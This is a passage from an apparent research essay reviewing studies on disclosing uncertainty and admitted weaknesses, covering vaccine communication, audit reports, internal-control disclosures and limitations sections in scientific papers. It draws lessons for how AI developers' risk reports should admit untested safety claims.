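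*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (2022) reports a randomised trial in which participants read a government announcement about a COVID-19 vaccine. One version gave a single figure for the vaccine's effectiveness, and the other gave a range and explained why the figure was uncertain. Participants then learned that the vaccine worked less well than the announcement had said. Trust in the government's representative generally fell, but it fell less among people who had read the uncertain version. The trial cannot show whether the range or the explanation protected trust, because the uncertain version contained both. It does suggest that developers who make confident untested claims risk losing trust later, especially if somebody will eventually test those claims.

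### Admitting an objection and answering it

A much older set of experiments in persuasion research tested "two-sided" messages, which mention points against the writer's own position. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) summarises Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis of these experiments. Messages that raised an objection and refuted it were more persuasive than messages that ignored it (average correlation 0.08, 42 studies), while messages that raised an objection without refuting it were less persuasive (−0.05, 65 studies). Both effects are small, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.16 and −0.10.

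The effects of two-sided messages largely cancel out across studies. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, re-analysed all 107 comparisons, which had 20,111 participants, and found an average correlation of −0.002. They also calculated that the result of a new study would probably fall between −0.277 and 0.273. A two-sided message could therefore help or hurt by a fair amount in any particular case, and the average gives almost no guidance on which to expect.

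If a developer writes only "Nobody has tested whether our monitoring would catch sabotage", the objection goes unanswered. The developer could also argue that the model is too weak to carry out sabotage, and cite tests of that weakness. O'Keefe's results favour this fuller version, which is also more informative if the tests are sound. But these studies measured how far readers moved towards the writer's position, whether or not the writer was right, so a glib answer to an admitted gap might persuade readers as well as a good one.

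O'Keefe also found that, outside advertising, messages gained credibility when they refuted an objection but not when they merely mentioned it. Martin Eisend's 2006 meta-analysis found that two-sided advertisements were more credible than one-sided ones. O'Keefe and Hoeken left it out of their review because it included several results from the same messages or participants, which makes the evidence look more plentiful than it is. Advertising may also differ because shoppers expect sellers to hide every fault, so an admitted fault surprises them, and the seller can choose one that hardly matters. AI developers are sellers too, but an untested safeguard against sabotage is a more serious fault than a limited choice of colours.

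### When disclosure makes the advice worse

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, studied the disclosure of a conflict of interest. Participants estimated the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who could examine the jar closely advised them on its value. Some advisers earned more when the participants' estimates were accurate, and others when they were high. In some rounds, participants knew that their adviser earned more from high estimates.

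Advisers with the conflict gave higher figures than advisers without one, and their figures were higher still when the estimators knew about it. The estimators discounted the advice, but too little to offset the extra exaggeration. Their estimates were less accurate and they earned less than when the conflict stayed hidden, while the advisers earned more. Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers may exaggerate because they expect estimators to discount their advice, or because they feel free to push their own interest once they have given fair warning.

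Readers do react to such disclosures. Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues combined 61 papers in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* and found that disclosing sponsorship lowered both credibility and attitudes to the brand. The jar experiment suggests that readers can react in the right direction but too weakly. It is one of the few experiments here that can show this, because the coins had a true value against which to measure readers' trust. Van der Bles and Koetke and their colleagues recorded whether trust rose or fell, but not whether it moved closer to the level the claim deserved.

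The comparison with AI has limits. An adviser who discloses a conflict of interest gives readers reason to doubt everything the adviser says, whereas a developer who admits a gap in testing shows them which claim to doubt. In neither case do readers know how much to discount what they are told. The effect of disclosure on the discloser may carry over more directly. After writing "untested" beside a safeguard, a company's staff may feel that they have dealt with the problem and keep relying on the safeguard. The developer also has a conflict of interest whatever it admits, because it earns money by releasing the model.

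### How far the public resembles an auditor

Of the 48 publications that Gustafson and Rice reviewed, 23 relied on students or university staff. Most of the others recruited members of the general public, who read a short text once and had no stake in the answer. An auditor of a risk report has weeks to read it, some technical training and a professional reputation to protect. Auditors also expect uncertainty, which may matter a good deal. Gustafson and Rice cite experiments in which people who saw science as a continuing debate responded better to uncertainty than people who expected absolute truths from it.

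A few studies hint at how more knowledgeable readers differ. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (2025), people rated their trust in a scientist whose claim someone else disputed. Trust averaged 5.83 when the critic was an expert on the subject and 6.54 when the critic's expertise lay elsewhere. It was also slightly lower when the critic had no vested interest. Only the more scientifically literate readers made these distinctions. In the large vaccine experiment on Gustafson and Rice's list, uncertainty did more harm among readers with high literacy. Gretton and Mastroianni report a study in which casual hedges such as "sort of" worsened readers' impression of a writer, but only among readers who scored lower on scientific reasoning.

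These results suggest that experts pay less attention to how a doubt is worded and more to what it implies about the evidence. If so, an expert would lower their belief in an untested claim by more than a lay reader would, but would think no worse of the developer for sounding unsure. Experts also know which tests were feasible, so they could forgive a developer for not testing something that nobody knows how to test, but judge it harshly for skipping a routine check. This is a conjecture, because a member of the public who does well on a science quiz is still very different from an auditor. Experiments on investors and jurors, and a trial that added limitations sections to research abstracts, come somewhat closer.

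These experiments also provide little evidence about how marking some claims as uncertain affects trust in the rest. In the ten-claim example, marking three claims raised a rational reader's confidence in the other seven. Van der Bles and colleagues came closest to testing this in two of their experiments, where they asked participants how much they trusted government statistics in general. Stating uncertainty about one figure did not significantly raise or lower that trust. But each participant saw only one version of the text, so they could not compare a source that disclosed uncertainty with one that did not. Regulators can make that comparison because they read documents from several developers.

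An experiment on AI documentation could fill much of this gap. Researchers could write a risk report with ten claims, settle in advance which ones are true, and give auditors copies with the untested claims marked, unmarked or covered only by a general disclaimer. Some copies could also carry a certificate from an outside reviewer. The auditors would state their confidence in each claim, rate the developer's honesty and competence, and decide whether to approve the release. Because the researchers would know which claims were true, they could test whether the marks made the auditors more accurate, as well as whether they changed the auditors' trust in the developer.

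## What audit research shows about admitted doubt

Accounting researchers have spent about two decades studying how investors and lenders respond when someone admits a doubt about a company's accounts. Investors and lenders lose money when they trust the wrong company, so they have more reason to read carefully than most volunteers in a psychology experiment.

A company's managers prepare its financial statements, and the company pays a licensed outside accountant, called an auditor, to check them. The auditor works out where the statements are most likely to be wrong, tests a sample of the records, and questions the managers about estimates, such as the value of a business the company has bought. The auditor then publishes an opinion on whether the statements are fair "in all material respects", meaning free of errors large enough to matter to an investor. Most companies on large stock markets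 get a clean opinion, so for decades investors learned little from it except that the company had passed.

This process can produce two kinds of admission. The auditor can identify an item as especially hard to judge, which American rules call a critical audit matter and most other countries call a key audit matter. The company can also admit a material weakness, a flaw in its financial controls serious enough that a major misstatement could go undetected. A material weakness is more like an untested AI safeguard, because in both cases a system meant to catch problems may fail to do so. With a critical audit matter, the auditor has already done the difficult check and still signed the accounts.

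### When the auditor names the hardest judgments

Britain began requiring auditors to name such items in 2013, and the United States followed for its largest companies in 2019. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB, 2017) said it adopted the American rule to narrow the gap between what auditors know and what investors know. That rule requires auditors to name each matter that took especially challenging, subjective or complex judgment, and to explain how the audit addressed it.

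Before the rules on critical audit matters were final, Christensen, Glover and Wolfe (2014) ran an experiment with business school graduates who buy individual shares. One group read a standard audit report, a second read a report with an added paragraph about a hard-to-value item, and a third read the same information in management's footnotes. Those who read the auditor's paragraph were more likely to change their investment decision than those in either other group. The effect shrank when a further paragraph explained how the auditor had resolved the matter.

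A gap that a developer admits in its own report resembles the footnote. If these results carry over, readers will react more when an outside reviewer names the gap than when the developer does, even if the wording is the same. Resolved matters had a weaker effect, which also fits O'Keefe's finding that an objection does less harm once the writer has answered it. But Christensen and colleagues measured whether people changed their decisions, which doesn't show whether the new decisions were better.

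Professional readers may be harder to influence. Boolaky and Quick (2016), in *Bank Directors' Perceptions of Expanded Auditor's Reports*, gave 105 bank directors different versions of an audit report and asked about the quality of the accounts and the audit, and whether they would approve a loan. Adding key audit matters made no material difference, but stating how much assurance the audit provided had a positive effect. An experiment of this size could easily miss a modest effect, but it suggests that bankers want to know how far they can rely on the whole document as well as which parts were difficult.

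Kachelmeier, Rimkus and colleagues (2020), in *The Forewarning Effect of Critical Audit Matter Disclosures Involving Measurement Uncertainty*, tested how MBA students, financial analysts and attorneys responded to critical audit matters about figures that were hard to measure. These disclosures lowered readers' confidence before any misstatement had come to light. They also served as a forewarning, so readers blamed the auditor less if the figure later turned out to be wrong. University of Texas at Austin's *New 'Critical Audit Matters' Serve as Warning for Investors* (2016), an account of this research, describes the effect as an implied disclaimer of the auditor's responsibility for certain areas.

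Other researchers have asked people to play jurors in a lawsuit against an auditor who missed a misstatement. *The art of conversation*, a review by Minutti-Meza (2021), reports that the results conflict. Brasel and colleagues (2016) found that jurors held the auditor less liable if the audit report had named a critical audit matter, while Gimbar and colleagues (2016) found that jurors held the auditor more liable. Kachelmeier and colleagues trace the difference to how uncertain the figure was. If nobody could have estimated the figure precisely, a juror may accept that investors had fair warning. If careful checking could have settled it, the juror may take the warning as a sign that the auditor knew where to look and still missed the error. Readers of a risk report may likewise judge a developer more harshly for a test that staff skipped than for one that nobody knows how to run.

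The forewarning effect also gives auditors a reason to name more matters than they need to, since each one may reduce their liability. Dropping a matter later is risky. In an experiment by Vinson and colleagues, which Minutti-Meza also describes, jurors judged an auditor more negligent when the auditor had dropped a critical audit matter than when the report still included it. They were also harsher when the matter had appeared for several years than when it had appeared once. A developer that publishes every few months may face both problems. If it repeats an admitted gap in every report, readers will ask why it has not run the test, and if it removes the admission without explaining what changed, they may suspect concealment.

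In an experiment by Asbahr and Ruhnke, auditors proposed smaller corrections to an accounting estimate when it was going to appear as a key audit matter. Asbahr and Ruhnke suggest that writing about the problem gave the auditors a moral licence to leave it alone. Advisers with conflicts of interest also behaved worse after a disclosure in an experiment by Cain and colleagues, but two experiments are not enough to show that an AI company's staff would do the same.

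### Why share prices barely moved

The British rule created a natural experiment because from 2013 it applied to companies with a premium listing on the London Stock Exchange but not to those on its junior market, AIM. Gutierrez, Minutti-Meza and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of adopting an expanded auditor's report in the United Kingdom*, compared the two groups from two years before the change to two years after. If investors learned something from the new reports, share prices and trading volumes should have moved more than before when premium-listed companies published them, with no such change on AIM. They found no evidence of this. Neither the length of the audit report nor the number of risks listed in it made a detectable difference.

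Lennox, Schmidt and Thompson (2022), in *Why are expanded audit reports not informative to investors?*, tested three explanations and found support for only one, that investors already knew about the risks the reports described. The researchers searched each company's earlier annual reports, earnings announcements and calls with analysts, and found that it had already disclosed the vast majority of those risks. The evidence did not suggest that investors needed more time to digest the reports, since prices did not move over longer periods either. Nor were the risks irrelevant to a company's value, since they were related to how investors valued its earnings and assets.

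Lennox and colleagues found no effect, and calculated that with their sample they would probably have detected a price movement of about 0.19 per cent for each additional risk, or £1.9 million for a company worth £1 billion. Any average effect they missed was therefore probably small.

Their result also explains much of the conflict between findings from laboratory experiments and findings from the market. Volunteers in an experiment know only what the researchers give them, so they learn something new from a warning paragraph. Investors who follow a company have usually heard about its uncertain contracts already. Lennox and colleagues therefore show that readers learn little from an admission of something they already know, which gives little reason to think that readers ignore admissions of doubt.

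Most later studies agree. Gutierrez, Minutti-Meza and colleagues (2025), in *The consequences of expanded audit reports for small and risky companies*, found that the rule's effect was again negligible when it reached AIM in 2017, even though small companies attract less outside scrutiny and their audit reports ought to tell investors more. In Hong Kong, Liao, Minutti-Meza and colleagues (2022), in *Consequences of the Adoption of the Expanded Auditor's Report*, concluded that the reports contained little that was specific to the company or relevant to its value. These studies are not fully independent, because Minutti-Meza worked on all three and also wrote the review, but Lennox and colleagues reached a similar conclusion separately.

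The American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper* on US critical audit matters reports that most contained nothing new to the market, but that prices fell when a matter was unexpected. *Unintended Effects of Critical Audit Matters* (2024) summarises work by Klevak, Livnat, Pei and Suslava on the first American disclosures, made between July 2019 and May 2020, which found that companies whose auditors wrote more about such matters had lower returns, more volatile shares and more disagreement among analysts. The auditors' words may have caused this, or auditors may write more about companies already in trouble.

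Lenders may have learned more from the reports than shareholders did. Minutti-Meza reports that Porumb and colleagues found that British companies got less stringent loan terms after the rule took effect, and that companies with fewer named risks got somewhat better terms than those with more. If so, lenders used the reports to tell safer borrowers from riskier ones, which is how readers should use an admitted gap. This is hard to reconcile with the 105 bank directors, who paid so little attention to key audit matters.

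Much also depends on the auditor's wording. In its 2016 audit report on Carillion, a large British construction contractor, the accounting firm KPMG named three key audit matters: revenue from contracts, revenue from a licensing agreement, and goodwill, the premium a company has paid for businesses it bought. Carillion revealed severe financial problems in 2017 and collapsed the next year, and alleged irregularities emerged in the areas KPMG had named. Minutti-Meza doubts that the wording would have led an investor to question the company's estimates, because it didn't make clear that anything might be wrong in those areas. Similarly, in an AI developer's risk report, "monitoring is an area of significant judgment" would tell a reader much less than "nobody has tested whether our monitoring would catch sabotage."

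Minutti-Meza argues that auditors can comply with the rules without revealing anything sensitive or new, and that they have little to gain from doing more. Candour does not raise their fees, and it can lead to arguments with the client or a lawsuit. In Australia, Kend and Nguyen found that companies averaged two key audit matters in both 2017 and 2018, and that 70 per cent had the same topics in both years. Regular readers have little reason to look at a list that seldom changes, even though some problems do last for years. In Britain, Rousseau and Zehms found that the individual partner who signed the audit explained 10 to 19 per cent of the variation in these disclosures, while the firm explained only 2 to 5 per cent. Differences between two companies' disclosures therefore partly reflect which partners signed the audits.

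According to *PCAOB Investor Advisory Group Reports on CAMs* (2026), people in the United States now pay less attention to critical audit matters, and auditors report fewer of them. In January 2026 the advisory group called for better disclosures and described Britain's as superior, as Ho reports in *PCAOB Advisory Group Report Calls for Improved Critical Audit Matters*. In *Key audit matters*, Elmarzouky, Hussainey and Abdelfattah reviewed 119 articles and reports from 2013 to 2023. They concluded that these disclosures affect financial reporting, but that researchers still need to establish whether they improve it.

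### When managers admit bad news themselves

AI developers write about their own work in a risk report, so they are more like managers who admit a problem than auditors who name a difficult item in somebody else's accounts.

Mercer (2005), in *The fleeting effects of disclosure forthcomingness on management's reporting credibility*, tested whether investors give managers credit for being forthcoming. In the short term they did, especially when the news was bad. But in the long term, investors rated managers who reported good earnings as more credible than those who reported bad earnings, whether or not the managers had been forthcoming beforehand. Investors seem to have ended up judging the managers' honesty by the company's results.

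This is hard to reconcile with the COVID-19 vaccine trial, in which an honest warning reduced the loss of trust when the vaccine disappointed. Another accounting researcher, Eric Gooden, has also challenged it. According to IR Impact's *IR Papers* (2013), a short report in a trade publication, Gooden ran two experiments in which being forthcoming improved managers' long-term credibility. The benefit was larger when the news was bad and among people deciding whether to buy shares rather than existing shareholders. Gooden emphasises a consistent record of openness, which may well be harder to forget than a single admission.

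Gooden and Nicole Holden's *Long-term management reporting credibility data from an accounting experiment* (2026) has since provided data that can help with this disagreement. Participants played either current shareholders or potential investors in an invented company. Only some received an honest warning from management that earnings would be poor. Everyone then learned the bad news and rated management's credibility again two weeks later. That is long enough for the first impression of honesty to wear off, but short compared with the months between risk reports.

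Barton and Mercer (2005), in *To blame or not to blame*, gave 124 financial analysts disclosures in which managers blamed poor results on temporary outside causes. When the analysts found the explanation plausible, they valued the company more highly than if managers had given none, but such explanations could also backfire. The analysts judged the substance of the excuse, which supports the guess that expert readers care less about tone than the public does.

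Share prices offer evidence from outside the laboratory. Section 302 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 produces disclosures about companies' internal controls that no auditor has checked, while section 404 requires an annual report on those controls in which the auditor also takes part. Beneish, Billings and Hodder (2008), in *Internal control weaknesses and information uncertainty*, studied 330 companies that disclosed weaknesses under section 302. After adjusting for market movements, the companies' shares fell by an average of 1.8 per cent, and investors began to demand a higher return for holding them.

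The fall varied because investors reacted to how severe a weakness was and whether the company described it vaguely. Kim and Park (2009), in *Market uncertainty and disclosure of internal control deficiencies*, found a milder reaction when the disclosure reduced uncertainty about the company. An investor who already suspects trouble may be relieved to learn where it is. A respected auditor also helps. The fall was smaller for clients of the four largest accounting firms, according to *Researcher*, an Accounting Today report on Hodder's work.

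A company's shares should be worth less once investors learn that its controls are poor, just as belief in a safeguard should fall when its developer admits it is untested. A fall of 1.8 per cent therefore does not show that investors punish candour. Measuring the effect of candour itself requires comparing these companies with others that had the same kind of weakness and did not admit it.

### Companies that admitted weaknesses and companies that did not

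Control weaknesses that companies don't disclose are hard to study, but some are discovered later, when a company has to restate, or correct, its published accounts. Rice and Weber (2011), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, used these restatements to identify companies whose controls had been weak when they published the wrong figures. Only 32.4 per cent of these companies had reported a material weakness in their control reports at the time. The rest had stated that their controls were effective, and their auditors had agreed.

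Some of these companies may not have known about the weakness, since a company that looks less carefully finds fewer problems. But Rice and Weber also found signs that incentives mattered. Larger companies, companies that needed to raise outside capital, and companies that paid their auditor more for non-audit services were less likely to report a weakness that existed. Companies were more likely to report one if they were in poor financial health, had a history of reporting problems, or had recently changed managers or auditors. New managers are presumably more comfortable admitting a weakness because they can blame their predecessors. Fraud may also explain some of the failure to report. Ege, one of the researchers on a study of control weaknesses and fraud, suggested in a press release that the results might explain why some companies are reluctant to report (American Accounting Association,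 2017).

Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu then studied what happened to 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and 2010. Of these, 134 had reported a material weakness beforehand and 525 had not. The researchers controlled for the size and duration of the misstatement and the stock market's reaction to the correction. The American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404* gives the differences between the two groups.

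| What followed the restatement | How much more likely if the company had admitted a weakness first |
|---|---|
| Enforcement action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | About 6% |
| Class-action lawsuit | 5 to 10% |
| New chief executive or finance chief within a year | 15 to 26% |
| New auditor | 6 to 9% |

The companies that had warned investors did no better on any of these measures, and did worse on most. This was still true when the researchers looked only at cases with evidence of deliberate misreporting, where regulators should have been most eager to punish companies that gave no warning. They had expected light penalties for hiding a weakness, but were more surprised to find companies penalized for admitting one.

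Part of the explanation is legal. To sue a company for misreporting, investors have to show intent, and managers who have admitted that their controls were weak cannot easily claim that the error surprised them. Weber says in UConn School of Business' *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (2015) that the SEC also has an easier case when executives have said in advance that they knew something was wrong. In the theory of disclosure, an admission works as a signal if it hurts a dishonest company more than an honest one. Here the law increased the legal risk for any company that admitted a weakness, while those that stayed silent could defend themselves by saying they hadn't known.

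The comparison is less damning than it looks. Of the 525 companies that had not reported a weakness, 314 acknowledged one when they restated. The other 211 did not, and some of them may have had no material weakness to admit, which would have given regulators good reason to treat them more gently. Companies in poor health also admit more weaknesses, so the 134 may have been in worse shape than the others in ways the researchers could not fully control for. Some executives may have lost their jobs for running the company badly.

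The sample also leaves out every company that admitted a weakness, fixed it and never had to restate, so the study cannot establish that candour is harmful overall. An invented example shows why. 1,000 companies admit a weakness and 1,000 others keep quiet about the same one. Admitting it pushes managers to repair their controls, so only 100 of the candid companies later restate, compared with 200 of the silent ones. The SEC acts against 16 per cent of the candid companies that restate and 10 per cent of the silent companies that do. Candour looks harmful among companies that restate, but the SEC has acted against only 16 of the 1,000 candid companies, compared with 20 of the 1,000 silent ones, so admitting the weakness was safer. Nothing in the study shows that admissions prevent restatements this often. The study does establish that once something has gone wrong, a company cannot count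 on leniency for having given a warning.

Auditors do not appear to offer leniency either. Under the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard 14*, they must find evidence to support managers' explanations of significant unusual transactions, and do more work if an explanation seems implausible or too vague to be useful. A client who volunteers a problem may save the auditor time finding it, but the auditor still has to check how far it extends. Rice and Weber found that companies were more likely to report a weakness when the auditor had put in more effort, so some companies that seemed to volunteer a problem may have done so because the auditor was about to find it anyway. An admission is therefore weaker evidence that a company is honest than it first seems, though it is good evidence that someone was checking the company.

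### What changes when the company builds AI

Shareholders learned little from critical audit matters because they had usually heard about the problems already. Readers of an AI risk report rarely have, because there are few earlier documents from which an outsider could learn, for example, that a company never tested its monitoring for sabotage. An admitted gap in a risk report is therefore more like the unexpected critical audit matters in the United States, which did lower share prices. It should affect readers' beliefs more than most of the audit evidence suggests, and it will probably first lower their confidence in the claim it concerns.

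Accountants also have a shared definition of a material weakness, developed through years of rules and enforcement. AI developers have no settled standard for which gaps they must admit or how demanding an exercise must be to count as a test. One company could stage three simple acts of sabotage and call its monitoring tested, while another could stage fifty difficult ones and still call its evidence weak. A reader who counted admissions against a company would trust the first more, even though the second had tested its monitoring more thoroughly. Even in auditing, with its much more detailed rules, disclosures vary with the partner who signs the report.

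An investor who reads about a critical audit matter can also take some comfort from the accompanying clean opinion, because a licensed accountant has examined the rest of the accounts and could be sued for getting them wrong. No licensed profession provides comparable assurance for risk reports. *How Do Investors Assess the Credibility of Management Disclosures?* (Mercer, 2004) lists outside assurance as one of four things investors consider when deciding whether to believe managers, along with the managers' incentives, their reputation and the nature of the disclosure. Without that assurance, readers of a risk report have to rely more on the developer's reputation.

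A developer's list of gaps may be incomplete. Fewer than a third of the companies in Rice and Weber's sample reported weaknesses that they were legally required to report, even though an auditor reviewed their controls. A voluntary list that no auditor has checked probably leaves out more. Companies that needed capital were also among those less likely to report weaknesses, and many AI developers depend on raising outside capital.

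The audit researchers could work this out only because restatements eventually exposed what companies had left unsaid. AI developers have published a few corrections that resemble small restatements, including OpenAI's revised health scores for Astra and Anthropic's amended passage on monitoring. Outsiders would need many more to calculate how often untested safety claims turn out to be false, or to tell whether developers that admit gaps are more reliable about everything else. Until then, readers may judge developers by results, as Mercer's investors did. Results would be a poor guide to claims about rare disasters, because even a developer that never tested its monitoring, and never admitted it, would probably get through the year without one.

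## Limitations sections in scientific papers

Scientists writing up a study make a choice much like an AI developer's. They usually know the study's weaknesses better than anyone else, and they decide how many to mention. Many papers have a limitations section, where the scientists state what the study could not establish. They write it partly for people who may rely on the results and partly for peer reviewers, the researchers who advise a journal or conference on whether to publish the paper.

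### How often authors admit a weakness

In 2007 John Ioannidis published a keyword search of 400 papers that had appeared in highly cited journals in 2005. Only 17 per cent contained a word such as "limitation" or "caveat", and 1 per cent had one in the abstract, according to The Embassy of Good Science's summary of the study, *Limitations are not properly acknowledged in the scientific literature*. No paper mentioned a limitation that affected its conclusions.

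Ter Riet, Chesley and colleagues (2013), in *All That Glitters Isn't Gold*, had pairs of reviewers read 300 biomedical papers from 2007, because a keyword search misses limitations described in other words. They found at least one limitation in 73 per cent of the papers, with a median of three. But only 5 per cent had one in the abstract, which is all that some clinicians see. Of the 219 papers with a limitation, 183 had conclusions that made no allowance for it.

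The same survey found that industry-supported studies listed about 0.65 fewer limitations than others, after adjusting for study design, size, journal and quality. Companies may be less candid, or they may pay for studies with fewer flaws to admit. The adjustment for quality was too crude to settle which explanation is right, because it only sorted studies into good and less than good.

Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *Frequency of limitations statements in original research articles*, trace the advice to discuss limitations to requirements that medical journal editors issued in 1991. CONSORT, a reporting checklist for randomised trials, followed in 1996 and asked authors to discuss sources of bias and imprecision. Its editors have updated it three times since, but the *CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025) still finds "overwhelming evidence" that trial reporting falls short. One reason may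 be that some leading medical journals do not require authors to follow any formal guideline when they submit.

Reviewers and editors seem to have more influence. *Impact of peer review on discussion of study limitations* (Keserlioglu, Kilicoglu and ter Riet, 2019) compares the submitted and published versions of 446 trial reports, using software. The average number of sentences about limitations rose from 2.48 to 3.87, and of the 202 manuscripts that began with none, 63 gained at least one. However, the wording of claims became no more cautious. Some of the candour in published papers therefore comes from reviewers asking for it, just as some companies admit a material weakness because the auditor is about to find it.

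### Three hundred clinicians and two extra sentences

Yavchitz, Ravaud and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews*, tested whether admitted limitations change what expert readers believe. A systematic review is a paper that gathers and appraises all the studies on a question. The researchers chose 30 published reviews whose abstracts favoured the treatment, and prepared two versions of each abstract, one without a limitations section and one with a limitations section of at most two sentences. A team member wrote these sections from problems in the full paper, such as small samples, poorly designed studies or widely differing results. The researchers also hid the names of the treatments, authors and journals so that readers could not judge by reputation.

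The readers were 300 clinicians who had each been the contact author on a published clinical trial. Three-quarters had more than ten years of clinical experience, and just over half had written a systematic review. Each read one abstract, which a computer had randomly chosen to be a version with or without a limitations section. They then answered five questions on a scale from 0 to 10, without knowing what the experiment was testing. In the table, a minus sign means ratings were lower with the limitations section. The 95 per cent interval gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well.

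| Question | Average without limitations | Average with limitations | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the results (main question) | 4.6 | 4.4 | −0.2 (−0.7 to 0.4) |
| Confidence in the conclusion | 4.1 | 4.0 | −0.1 (−0.6 to 0.5) |
| Confidence that the treatment could benefit patients | 4.4 | 4.3 | −0.1 (−0.7 to 0.4) |
| Likely influence on the reader's own practice | 3.8 | 3.8 | 0.1 (−0.5 to 0.6) |
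| How rigorously the reviewers worked | 4.1 | 4.4 | 0.4 (−0.2 to 1.0) |

None of the differences was statistically significant, but that does not prove the limitations had no effect. Yavchitz and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a one-point fall in confidence in the results, and the interval excludes an average fall that large. A half-point fall or a small rise would still fit the data. The largest fall inside the interval is about 0.3 of a standard deviation, slightly less than the falls in belief among members of the public who read about a study's limits in Koetke and colleagues' interview experiment.

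The last question, about how well the authors did their job, is the closest the trial comes to measuring developer credibility. Experts rated rigour slightly higher when the limitations section was included. The difference could easily be chance, but the interval includes at most a small drop in ratings for authors who admit weaknesses. This offers some reassurance to a developer worried about looking incompetent to auditors.

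Yavchitz and colleagues suggest that the experts barely reacted because they already knew what tends to go wrong in systematic reviews. Their confidence was below the middle of the scale even without the limitations section, so they may have already allowed for the reviews' weaknesses. Investors also reacted little to audit reports that described risks they had already heard about. The experts' reaction may also have been small because the added sentences were neutral in tone and the abstract's conclusion was the same in both versions.

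The example that the researchers print, a review of two chemotherapy treatments for advanced urothelial cancer, suggests another possible reason. Readers of either version learned of a serious limitation, that the included trials reported too little to assess survival, and the conclusion repeated it. The extra section added that the trials were small, that none was blinded and that two had stopped early. If other abstracts were similar, the researchers' trial was partly comparing abstracts that admitted some limitations with abstracts that admitted slightly more, which would make any effect harder to find.

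Doctors do respond to other kinds of disclosure. Yavchitz and colleagues cite earlier research in which readers thought less of a study's methods, and were less willing to believe it, when a note told them that industry had paid for it. Perhaps they could not have guessed the source of funding, whereas experienced readers already expect small samples and unblinded trials.

An average over 30 abstracts can also hide the ideal response, in which readers lose a lot of confidence in the worst reviews and little or none in the best. Only five people read each version of each abstract, far too few to check for this, and the researchers did not report whether readers had more confidence in the better reviews. None of the five questions was about whether readers had noticed the added sentences.

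These clinicians resemble auditors and outside AI researchers much more closely than students or shoppers do. But like most of the limitations in the experiments on the public, the ones they read about still left some evidence for the claim, since each review included at least four trials. The Yavchitz trial is therefore better evidence about caveats on tested claims than about caveats on untested claims. Yavchitz and colleagues called for other researchers to repeat it, including with less expert readers.

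### When conferences make the section compulsory

Machine learning researchers publish mostly at conferences, and the largest have gone further than medical journals. In 2021 NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, introduced a checklist that encouraged authors to describe their limitations. The checklist is now mandatory, and NeurIPS (2026) instructs reviewers in its handbook that authors should be "rewarded rather than punished" for being open about them. Under its separate reviewing guidelines (NeurIPS, 2026), reviewers judge a paper's quality partly by how honestly its weaknesses are described.

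The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), whose conferences cover research on language models, requires a dedicated limitations section. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for these conferences, rejects any paper without one before review. The section doesn't count towards the page limit, and authors may not use it to present new results. *ACL'23 Peer Review Policies* (2023) asked reviewers not to penalise authors for "seriously thinking through the limitations of their work", partly because later researchers need the information.

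The rule made limitations sections standard almost at once. In *What Limits Us?*, Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues (2026) collected 16,067 limitations sections from ACL and its sister conference EMNLP between 2020 and 2025, and classified their contents with a language model. Before the requirement, fewer than one paper in ten had such a section. At EMNLP 2022, the first conference to require it, 97.8 per cent of papers had one, and by EMNLP 2025 all did.

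Universal compliance also meant that readers could no longer learn anything about authors from the mere presence of a limitations section, as they might have when few volunteered one. They had to judge by its contents. Regulators would face the same trade-off if they required AI developers to list their untested claims. They would get lists from secretive companies as well as candid ones, but would then have to judge the quality of each list.

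Limitations sections now cover more kinds of limitation in less depth. Thaeprasit and colleagues found that the average section at EMNLP 2025 covered about three kinds, compared with fewer than two in 2020, while the typical length settled at around 140 words, or under 50 words for each kind. The most common kind is now a limit of scope, such as testing only small models or only English. It appears in over 65 per cent of papers, up from about 30 per cent in 2020. The spread of large language models may explain part of that rise, since few university researchers can afford to test the biggest ones.

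Different research areas also report much the same limitations. Of 1,160 combinations of research area and type of limitation, only 32 differed significantly from the average for the field. This looks like boilerplate, but the test was strict and many combinations were rare, so it could have missed real differences. Researchers who use the same models and datasets would also share many limitations.

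Authors at large companies mentioned limits of scope less often than authors elsewhere (56.6 per cent versus 63.6 per cent). This was the only significant difference among 40 types of limitation. It may well reflect the companies' budgets rather than their honesty, because large companies can afford broader experiments.

### What authors fear and what reviewers do

Reviewers need instructions about limitations largely because authors don't trust them to treat limitations fairly. While developing *REAL ML*, a set of exercises to help people write about limitations, Smith, Amershi and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 machine learning researchers and six experts from neighbouring fields, and surveyed four more researchers. More than half raised the fear that admitting limitations would get a paper rejected. One said reviewers might reject a paper for listing too few or too many, and disclosed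 only a few even when they knew of others, so as not to give reviewers "fuel". Another stopped at three or four per paper. Two junior researchers recalled advisers telling them they had listed too many.

Fear also affected which limitations authors left out. One participant omitted limitations that could harm society because other papers in the field didn't mention them. Another described pressure to exaggerate how widely a method would work, "even if it isn't necessarily true". These omissions are more worrying than a short list because they concern the points on which readers are most likely to be misled.

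The interviews also covered what participants called "known unknowns", meaning things that researchers know they have not tested. These resemble untested claims in an AI risk report, and participants disagreed about whether to publish them. An expert in social science methods wanted researchers to disclose every "I don't know" and the conditions under which it applied. A cognitive psychologist objected that speculative warnings can do harm, citing advice to pregnant women that frightened people for decades before anyone checked it and found no risk. This is a fair objection to writing "this may be dangerous" without evidence. It is a weaker objection to writing "we have not tested whether this is dangerous", although anxious readers may not notice the difference.

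Smith and colleagues recruited most of their participants through Twitter, and people who volunteer for a study about limitations probably think about limitations more than most. The interviews are good evidence that authors hold back and of why they do, but they cannot show whether reviewers really punish candour.

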